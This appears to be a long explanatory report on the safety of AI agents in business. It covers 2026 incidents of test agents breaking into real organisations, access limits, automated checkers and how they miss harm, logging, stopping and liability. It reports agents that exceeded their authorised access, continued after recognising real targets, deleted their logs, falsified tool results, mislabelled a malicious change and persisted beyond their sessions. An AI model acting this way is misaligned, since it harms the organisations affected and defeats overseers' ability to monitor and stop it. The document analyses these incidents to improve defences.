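In 2026, several AI companies discovered that their models had broken into real organisations from test environments that were supposed to be isolated. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional company. They were told that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

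In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Mythos 5 published software that ran on 15 real systems, and the model got into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model compromised a third organisation's application. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs in late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by the time of the disclosure had not noticed anything.

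Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company after an error by Irregular gave the model internet access, according to a Reuters report in The News (2026). An unnamed source told Mann that the model had changed the company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). OpenAI described a similar case in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes.

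Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google said Gemini had stopped in each case before doing further damage. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. But Gemini stopped only after entering the companies' systems, and isolation should have kept it out.

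A model's own restraint is an unreliable substitute for a boundary. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but continued anyway. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because the research model was its newest, but acknowledges that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

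The failures were less independent than the number of companies involved suggests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures that followed Anthropic's to one scenario, in which a fictional company's name happened to match a real web domain. That scenario seems to account for only one of Anthropic's three incidents, since Anthropic says each involved a different scenario. The disclosures therefore show how one supplier's mistake can affect several customers at once, but they are poor evidence of how often isolation fails.

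The testing incidents also show that a boundary must be verified as well as specified. Everyone involved had a specification, and Anthropic had written it into the models' instructions. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck says that networks for such tests should block outgoing connections by default and log every attempt.

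Checking the boundary directly is much easier than waiting for an agent to cross it. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, someone watching 1,000 independent runs would have had less than a 10 percent chance of seeing one. A short program that tried to open an outside web page from the test machine would probably have found the open connection on its first attempt.

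A firm can test its other limits in the same way, by trying to spend £501, use yesterday's credential or read a file outside the agent's folder, all of which should fail. Because these rules are deterministic, the firm learns more from one such test than from one test of an agent, but the result holds only until something changes. Irregular recommends rechecking its scenarios before every run, partly because somebody may have registered a fictional company's name as a real domain since the last run.

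Irregular also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, since real attackers use the internet. The tester then has to verify a list of permitted connections, which is harder than confirming that there are none. No check covers a route that nobody has thought of. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

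In August, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter to Meta that called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and duties to disclose such incidents. These would apply to tests of the most advanced models, so a business that runs a purchasing agent would still have to check its own boundaries.

### How much access to give

Tight limits can make an agent useless. Kaptein and colleagues note that an engine which blocked every task would prevent all violations but produce no benefits. They suggest maximising the value of the agents' work while keeping expected violations within a fixed limit, but they ran no experiments, so they cannot say how much work a stricter limit would prevent. Computer Weekly reports that Gartner expects company leaders by 2030 to demand forecasts of "control friction", the productivity that people lose to security measures.

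The objection is strongest for agents with loosely defined goals. A nightly script needs the same files every time, so its owner can list them in advance. A coding agent works out which files it needs as it goes. A developer who asks it to fix a sales tax bug may not know that the fault is in a currency library the agent cannot open. If she has to grant access five times in an afternoon, she will be tempted to grant access to everything.

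But agents probably have no use for much of their access. The agent that fixes the tax bug needs the checkout code and a test database, but not access to customers' real payments. Vakulov repeats a claim that 90 percent of agents have broader permissions than they need, although he does not say who measured this. Removing access that an agent never uses does not reduce the work it can do for the firm.

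For the doubtful cases, Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new rule without enforcing it and recording what it would have blocked. If it would have stopped 40 emails in a month and 38 were harmless, the firm can narrow the rule before enforcing it. The agencies similarly advise starting with little access and expanding it gradually. The danger is that firms never stop expanding it. Joshi and colleagues cite reports of financial firms that relaxed their agents' limits a little at a time, until systems with a great deal of authority were still supervised as lightly as in a trial.

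A firm also has to choose between giving a few agents broad access and giving many agents narrow access. Suppose its work requires ten permissions. One agent with all ten can use them in 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, any of which might be harmful, such as reading customer records and then sending email. Five agents with two permissions each have only ten such pairs in total.

Splitting the work among five agents makes a successful attack more likely but usually limits the damage. If each agent has a 5 percent chance of falling under an attacker's control in a year, a single agent with all ten permissions has a 5 percent chance of losing them all. With five agents, the chance that at least one falls is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, but the attacker usually gets only two permissions. The expected loss is half a permission a year in both cases. The firm will usually prefer the larger chance of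 a smaller loss, but the advantage shrinks if all five agents run on the same model and a single malicious document can mislead them all.

The advantage also shrinks if the agents trust each other. McMullen warned that agents communicate through prompts and tend to trust one another, so an attacker who controls one may be able to instruct the rest. Five agents that pass on whatever they are told behave much like one agent with ten permissions. They also need five sets of credentials, five owners and a reliable list of which agents exist, and a small firm might struggle to manage them even if it manages one agent well.

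The best way to divide the work is to separate agents that read outsiders' messages from agents that can spend money, delete records or send data out. An attacker who hijacks the agent that reads invoices then can't use it to pay anyone. Splitting that agent's reading among five agents would add little protection and give the firm four more agents to look after.

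## AI systems that check agents

A spending limit can block a £40,000 order, but it can't be used to judge whether a £400 order makes sense. A person can judge that, although most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Developers of coding agents have therefore begun to replace the person with an automated checker, a second AI system that allows, blocks or flags an agent's actions. Unlike a fixed rule, the checker can assess a command against what the user asked for, and it can do this thousands of times a day, more often than a person could.

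Having an AI system check an agent's actions saves a lot of human attention. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions taken inside OpenAI by Codex, the company's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the agent's isolated workspace and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but the checker approved 713 of them and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask a person.

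Trębacz and colleagues prefer a separate checker to asking the agent itself whether each action is safe. Developers optimise the agent to finish its task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The checker only has to decide whether an action should run.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, Claude Code's automated checker, was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

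Many tool calls never reach the checker. According to Anthropic, the harness lets the agent read and search files without a check. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those edits in version history. The checker examines nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. Narrow permissions set by the user still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.

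The checker is a Claude model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision. It also removes tool outputs, such as the contents of web pages, because prompt injections usually arrive that way. A separate filter scans those outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

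The checker then applies more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data irreversibly, sending internal data outside or switching off logs. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Auto mode is meant to block actions like one in Anthropic's incident log, where a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to somebody else.

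Each check has up to two stages. In the first, the model decides whether to block the action without reasoning first, under instructions to err towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. The harness sends the agent the reason for any block, and ends the run if the blocks continue and no person is available to ask.

Auto mode also checks the instructions an agent gives a sub-agent. Otherwise the sub-agent's checker would wrongly classify the parent agent's instruction as a user request and treat the task as authorised.

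According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's checker reviews only actions that would cross the boundary of the isolated workspace, and it reads tool outputs and the agent's visible messages. This lets it find out where the agent got a job number, which auto mode's checker often can't do, but it also exposes the checker to any malicious text in those outputs. Anthropic found that its own checker got worse at catching overeager actions when given both tool outputs and agent messages.

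### Harm that the command does not show

An innocent-looking command can mislead a checker as well as a person. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a routine command for rebuilding software. Its effect depends on a file in the project, so it deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. If the agent had written that file during the run, auto mode's checker could have read its contents in an earlier tool call, but the checker has no such record of a file that existed before the run.

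Wu and colleagues tested this weakness by hiding deletions and overwrites inside tools that users had asked the agent to run. Under auto mode, 62.7 percent of these tasks ended in harm. In one task, the user asked for a database migration, and the command also deleted three tables.

Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated environment, gives an AI checker a short report of the command's effects, and reverses the command if the checker refuses it. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in checker with Caper, harm fell to 6.9 percent. On tasks that other researchers had designed, it fell less, from 14.8 to 10 percent.

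The team used an OpenAI model as the checker in both systems, so the results compare the designs but don't measure the product Anthropic ships. Caper also depends on being able to reverse the trial run. It can restore a deleted file but can't recall an email, so the researchers cut off the network while the command ran. This kind of trial run can't capture the effect of a purchasing agent's order, because that effect occurs at the supplier.

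### Counting misses and false alarms

In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls from the company's employees' work. It let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

The 17 percent figure is the most relevant to everyday mistakes, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The cases also include only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so they leave out harmful actions nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history.

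Suppose an agent takes N actions, of which a share h are harmful. If the checker misses a share m of the harmful actions and wrongly stops a share f of the harmless ones, then:

- harmful actions let through = N·h·m
- harmless actions stopped = N·(1 − h)·f

At Anthropic's rates, the checker lets through 17% of harmful actions and stops 0.4% of harmless ones. In 100,000 actions, assuming one in 1,000 is harmful, it would let through 17 harmful actions and stop the other 83, along with about 400 harmless ones. Only about one in six of its refusals would be justified. If one in 10,000 actions were harmful, fewer than two harmful actions would get through, but there would still be about 400 false alarms.

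Operators will notice a checker's false alarms before they notice the harmful actions it misses. A false alarm interrupts somebody's work immediately, whereas a missed action looks like any other successful action until somebody finds the damage. An operator who judges the checker by its refusals will think it far too strict and may loosen it. When OpenAI trained an AI code reviewer, it similarly accepted that the reviewer would catch somewhat fewer faults, because users bypass a system that raises too many false alarms.

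Auto mode's second stage is also meant to reduce false alarms. The first stage alone would miss 6.6 percent of harmful actions and stop 8.5 percent of harmless ones. In the example, adding the second stage avoids about 8,100 false alarms but lets through ten more harmful actions. This tradeoff may be sensible if those ten actions are minor, but not if one of them deletes a customer database.

A count of refusals is weak evidence that a checker works. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10 percent of one customer's sessions included a refusal, and treats this as evidence that the checker works. But if a checker wrongly refuses 0.4 percent of harmless actions, a session with 26 checked actions would have about a 10 percent chance of a refusal even if every action were harmless.

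Error rates also depend heavily on the task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left the scope or the risk vague. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far, partly because its checker never examined edits inside the project folder, which made up 37 percent of all the changes the agents made. Among the actions it did examine, the checker missed 70 percent of those that went too far and wrongly stopped 32 percent of the acceptable ones.

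Ji and colleagues chose these requests to be difficult, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's. But people often give vague instructions, and a firm whose staff do so should expect a miss rate above 17 percent.

### Adding a second checker

A firm might add a second checker to catch what the first one misses. Two checkers that each miss 20 percent of harmful actions together miss 4 percent if their errors are independent, but still 20 percent if they fail on the same cases. Adding a checker also increases false alarms, because either checker can stop a harmless action. Two checkers that each have a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent could stop up to 800 harmless actions in the example.

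Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much a second checker helps with agents' actions. The test included 560 actions that a checker should block. Two AI checkers each missed 10.5 percent of them. Both checkers missed the same action in 5.2 percent of cases, almost five times the roughly 1.1 percent expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4 percent, but only 1.3 percent got past both the rules and one of the AI checkers, close to the 1.4 percent expected from independent errors.

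Pairing an AI checker with the rules therefore worked better than pairing it with another AI checker, even though the rules missed more on their own. The result probably overstates the rules' value, because their developers had tuned them on many of the same cases. On a separate set of outside cases, the rules missed 53 percent, and their errors overlapped more with the AI checkers' errors.

Making one checker more accurate may not improve a combination of checkers either. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule set missed a fifth fewer cases, but combinations of three AI checkers had already caught all the cases the new rules caught.

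A second checker from another company may still make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so more accurate checkers might also share more of their mistakes.

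Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the formula is:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. A majority vote of all nine was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model.

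Classifying sentences is very different from approving shell commands, and AI checkers' errors overlap partly because some cases are hard. Yang estimated that difficulty explained between 32 and 62 percent of the overlap, depending on the method. Whatever the cause, a firm that multiplies two checkers' miss rates together will underestimate how often both miss the same harmful action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research on AI-written software in which mixing models improved reliability, but by less than half of what would be expected if the models failed independently. A second AI checker can therefore be worth having, but the firm should test both checkers on the same harmful actions to measure how often both miss.

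### A checker or a tired person

Anthropic also tested auto mode on the 1,053 dangerous commands that its paid testers saw. Auto mode caught 89 percent of them, while the testers caught 13.6 percent. Auto mode's catch rate stayed steady throughout a session.

| Who or what checks | Harmful actions tested | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | Clearly dangerous commands | 86% |
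| The same testers after 50 or more prompts | Clearly dangerous commands | About 95% |
| Auto mode | The same dangerous commands | 11% |
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Auto mode | Overreach on ambiguous requests, from Ji and colleagues | 81% |

Only the first three rows compare people and software on the same kind of task. Even there, the comparison leaves out false alarms, so a checker that blocked every command would have caught 100 percent. The difference is still large enough to show that auto mode is better than an inattentive person at spotting an obviously dangerous command. It does not show how auto mode would compare with a rested expert on an ambiguous one. Yan's participants, who were asked to approve each action in a simulated day, stopped about 60 percent of the overreach, but their tasks were different and harmful actions were common.

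Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary use, but users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was risky.

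Keeping an inattentive human reviewer in addition to the checker would have helped little. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. Adding the testers would have reduced the miss rate from 11.0 to 10.4 percent, but it would also have brought back all the prompts.

### A checker that also varies

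An automated checker is itself a language model, so tests cannot certify its next decision, just as they cannot certify an agent's next action. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their checker gives up determinism for flexibility, and say they do not expect systems of this kind to offer deterministic guarantees.

Variation in a checker's decisions does the most harm when a blocked agent tries again. Suppose the checker has a 17 percent chance of missing a harmful action each time the agent attempts it. Over three attempts, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.83³, or 43 percent. This is one reason for auto mode's limit of three refusals in a row. A deterministic checker that refused a request once would refuse an identical request every time, so repeating it would gain nothing. But the agent could reword the command, which might get past a deterministic checker as well.

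A firm doesn't need a certificate if it knows the checker's error rate and can tolerate the misses. This rate is easier to measure than an agent's error rate, because testers can show the checker thousands of recorded actions without carrying any of them out. But they have to know which model they are measuring. Yang requested one version of a Claude model and received an older one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was a field in the record of each call.

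Even a well-measured error rate does not limit the size of a single loss, so a purchasing agent with a good checker would still need a spending limit.

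## Logs, detection, stopping and undoing

Some harmful actions will get past both the permissions and the checker. Once such an action has begun, the firm has to notice it, work out which agent took it and for whom, stop it, and undo its effects.

A firm has to prepare in advance to be able to notice, trace, stop and undo what an agent does. To notice a problem, it needs monitoring on the systems the agent can reach and a person on call to judge the alerts. To trace an action, it needs a separate identity for each agent, so that a log entry leads to one run and the person who started it. To stop an agent, the firm needs a list of what is running, credentials it can revoke, and somebody with the authority to halt work. To undo an action, it needs something like a backup that the agent can't reach.

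A firm can have some of these abilities without the others. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained an intrusion into its systems by OpenAI's agents. Neither company knew at the time that the agents were responsible.

### What a usable record contains

Suppose a purchasing agent orders 1,000 pumps when the firm needed 100. To find out why, an investigator needs a record of:

- the instruction, including the operator's standing instructions
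- the exact model version and its settings
- everything the agent read, as it stood at the time
- every tool call and its result, with the time of each
- the credential the agent used, and the person or parent agent that gave it the task
- any approval, with the approver's name and what the screen displayed.

If the sales forecast was 1,000, the agent may have worked correctly from bad data. If the forecast was 100 but a supplier's email contained a request for 1,000, the investigator should suspect prompt injection. A log containing only the order would be the same in both cases.

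Shared credentials make such a record much less useful. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that attackers can steal keys that several agents share, and that acting under a false identity undermines accountability. OpenAI says in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that many of its research agents used one credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. A login to that service therefore couldn't identify the agent behind it, even when no attacker was involved.

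The record also has to be out of the agent's reach. The evaluation organisation METR sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some agents tried to delete their own logs but could reach only local copies. Others falsified the results of tool calls, which happened in about 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people, and the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. METR could not rule out subtler cases.

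OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors use different logs from the transcripts METR received. Either way, a firm would be wise to keep a second log in the systems the agent acts on. If the agent's transcript shows a harmless test but the payment service recorded a transfer, the mismatch exposes the falsification.

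Even good records have gaps and are expensive to read. METR's transcripts did not record when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times, and most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. The investigators spent about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits on AI agents to read the material. One of those agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

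Keeping full logs is also a risk, because the log of an agent that reads the payroll contains a copy of the payroll. A firm has good reason to restrict access to such logs and eventually delete them. But OpenAI found its agent's breach of an Australian government portal about two months after it happened, so logs kept for only 30 days would already have been deleted.

### Reruns and explanations

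People can use a record to establish what an agent did even if they can't reproduce it. Runs vary by chance, and the agent's surroundings will have changed since the original run. Somebody may have updated a forecast or deleted an email. In the Hugging Face attack, each agent was also responding to messages from hundreds of others, and rerunning a single agent would not recreate those messages.

METR could not rerun the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it limited the investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

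Reruns are most useful for testing causes. Suppose the investigator restores everything the purchasing agent read and runs the agent 20 times, and it orders 1,000 pumps in 15 of those runs. If it never places that order when the supplier's email is removed, this is strong evidence that the email caused the order, whereas the record showed only that the agent had read the email.

Asking the agent for an explanation is much easier, but the answer is weak evidence. The model generates its explanation like any other text, and the explanation can be plausible without matching what produced the order. The agencies also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

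During the attack, one agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an inaccurate, harmless-sounding description. When METR had another AI agent write up the episode, the write-up didn't make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. An AI-written summary is therefore not a safe substitute for reading the record.

The reasoning a model writes while it works is better evidence, because it comes before anyone asks questions. METR used such reasoning to conclude that agents knew the attack was outside their task but joined in because they thought it would help other agents. The reasoning is still text the model produced, and it does not show how the model came to reason that way.

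### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* gives the dates of the breach, its discovery and OpenAI's email to the government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting, gives the dates of the agency's response.

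| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens the files |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing old training and test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |
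| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

The government received notice 84 days after the breach. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 15 August, nobody noticed it for 58 days and OpenAI took another 26 to report it, so most of the delay came from slow detection. Albanese criticised the late notice and said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

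OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to know more of the facts before contacting anyone. He now thinks it is better to inform people even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The agency therefore depended on the agent's developer to notice the action and attribute it.

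Hugging Face's conduct in July supports Kwon's change of mind. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) within days of the intrusion, while it was still assessing whether customers were affected. It later corrected several details, including the length of the attack, as Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The errors in the early accounts did little obvious harm, and the early notice helped OpenAI recognise its own part in the attack.

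Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that this allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). This is a large improvement, but it is only one case, reported by the company itself.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence of events in the Hugging Face attack. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and looking for ways to cheat.

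| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which responders trace to agents in a test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents have taken control of an internal service. OpenAI takes the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents in the tests reach the public internet |
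| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its own agents as the likely source and informs Hugging Face |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a further version of the main model |

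OpenAI's monitoring had produced an alert two weeks before the attack, and responders had traced it to the right test. In May, an internal team had also seen an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission. The failure was mainly one of judgement. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so this account is the company's own.

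Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company then used AI agents to rebuild the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it could not tell from the log whose agents had broken in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it.

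OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the attack to OpenAI's agents by comparing evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Identifying the models took longer. METR concluded that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, but could not rule out that other models contributed slightly.

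OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company already knew what the attack looked like when it made this assessment, and a page helps only if somebody acts on it. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company is also building software to end a test when nobody answers the page. This would reverse the usual default for a human on the loop, which is that the system keeps running unless somebody intervenes.

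### How much an agent can do before anyone stops it

A firm can estimate its exposure, the number of actions an agent takes before it stops, with a simple formula:

exposure = r × (d + s)

Here r is the number of actions per minute, d is the number of minutes until somebody detects the problem, and s is the number of minutes from detection to an effective stop.

Suppose an agent wrongly changes four supplier records a minute. If a clerk notices after 45 minutes and takes five more minutes to stop it, the agent changes 4 × 50 = 200 records. If it starts at 6pm and the clerk notices at 9am, it changes 4 × 905 = 3,620. Ten copies making the same mistake overnight would change 36,200. Limiting each agent to two changes a minute would halve all these figures, and may be easier than getting somebody to notice twice as fast.

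According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of about 2.7 a minute. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something serious. If staff took 30 more minutes to decide what to do, agents working at that rate would take about 160 actions over the full hour. On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests, enough time for about 900 actions at the same rate. These figures are rough because the agents worked in bursts and Hugging Face later revised the attack's duration.

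Exposure measures the number of actions rather than the harm they cause, so it is a poor guide when one action does all the damage. In the Medicare case, earlier detection would have allowed an earlier warning, but it would not have kept the files private unless somebody had stopped the agent before it opened them.

### Why a stop command may not be enough

An agent's actions can continue to have effects after a stop command ends its run. The agent may have started sub-agents, scheduled a job for later or passed instructions to another agent. METR found that some agents in the July attack had arranged for information to reach the others after their own runs ended. On 19 July, agents in a separate test regained control of an internal OpenAI service by using material that earlier agents had left there.

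A copy is also easy to overlook. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that everything using the family of research models was shut down, but they found another, little-used version six days later. A firm therefore needs a current list of its agents that shows which agent started which.

A firm can stop an agent by revoking the credentials it needs to do harm, even if the agent is missing from the firm's list of agents. If each agent has its own credentials, the firm can stop a dangerous one without also shutting out the others, as it would have to if they all shared a credential.

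Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause damage. If the agent has removed stock from one warehouse's records but has not yet added it to another's, the stock is missing from both. Grouping such changes so that the database either completes or cancels them all is safer. The firm can then stop the agent at any moment, and should practise doing so before it needs to.

### What can be undone

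Actions differ greatly in how long they stay reversible and in what a firm needs to reverse them.

| Action | Can the firm reverse it? | Useful preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Code change | Usually, by restoring the previous version, but not everything the bad version did while it ran | Version history and a log of the data it changed |
| Deleted backup | Only if another copy exists or the deletion is not yet final | A copy the agent cannot delete |
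| Sent email | No, although the firm can send a correction | A delay before the email leaves the server |
| Payment | Yes, until the bank releases it. After that, the firm needs the bank or recipient to cooperate | A holding period before release |

A holding period is useful only if it lasts longer than the firm takes to notice a mistake and act. A two-hour delay on payments protects the firm during the day, when a clerk checks them every hour, but overnight payments, such as a refund requested at 3am, would have to wait until a clerk can check them in the morning.

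The harm from one action may also depend on another. A firm can restore a lost database from its backup or make a new backup from the database, but if an agent deletes both, there may be nothing left to restore. Deleting a backup therefore deserves stricter control than its apparent lack of immediate harm suggests.

Undoing an agent's work also requires knowing what it did. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems from scratch. Rebuilding is expensive and cannot recover information that has already left the firm, but it can be the only safe choice when nobody is sure they have found every change.

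### Who answers for harm that nobody approved

Several parties could be responsible for the purchase of the 1,000 pumps, though none of them chose it. An employee told the agent to restock, and the firm let it place orders without an approval gate. The model's developer may have released an update that made the agent misread forecasts, or the company that supplied the forecasting tool may have introduced an error.

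Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem. They argue that the EU's AI Act assumes clearly separate roles for the companies involved, but agents widen the gaps in what those companies know. Only the developer knows how the model was trained, and only the firm knows what it connected the model to. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that requiring providers to disclose information is enough to solve this.

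In one example, Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses were small, but blame could fall on the staff who exploited the system, the newspaper that hosted it or the company that built it.

The deploying firm should arguably be the first to answer to outsiders, because it chose how much authority to give the agent and could have set a spending limit. A supplier with 1,000 unwanted pumps should not have to investigate a language model to find out whom to approach. The firm could then try to recover its losses from the developer or the tool supplier if the record shows that either was at fault.

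The objection to always making the firm bear the whole loss is that a small firm cannot inspect a model and has little power to negotiate with its developer. The developer would also have less reason to prevent the next loss. Holding the developer liable for faults it could have found and fixed would meet this objection, but the firm would still have to prove the fault. A record of the model version might help by showing that the mistakes began the day after an update.

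The employee is usually a poor candidate for blame, because asking for a routine restock does not mean approving a tenfold order. An employee who ignored a clear warning would be harder to excuse.

The Medicare and Hugging Face cases involve fewer parties, because OpenAI built the models, ran them and set their tasks. Its agents exploited previously unknown flaws in another company's software, but OpenAI had chosen to run that software where the agents could reach it. The legal position is still unsettled, and in October the Australian government was considering whether the Medicare breach had broken the law.

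Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. If either case reaches a court, that could matter for criminal offences that require intent, but a company can be liable for carelessness without intending harm. California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy removes one defence, but it does not by itself settle how several defendants should share the cost.

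Liability does little for victims who do not know they were harmed. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The company has already told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents and is searching about 50 petabytes of data for more.

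## Agents that write and ship code

Software teams had tests, code review, version history and ways to restore an earlier release long before they had agents, so code is probably one of the safest kinds of work to give an agent. But an agent that writes code can often also run commands on live systems, where most of these protections do not apply.

### From bug report to live system

Suppose a developer fixes the sales tax bug herself. She edits a copy of the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which shows her colleagues the proposed change line by line. One of them reviews it and either asks for corrections or approves it. Somebody then merges the change into the main copy of the code and deploys it to the live system.

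| Step | What a person traditionally decided | What an agent can now do alone |
|---|---|---|
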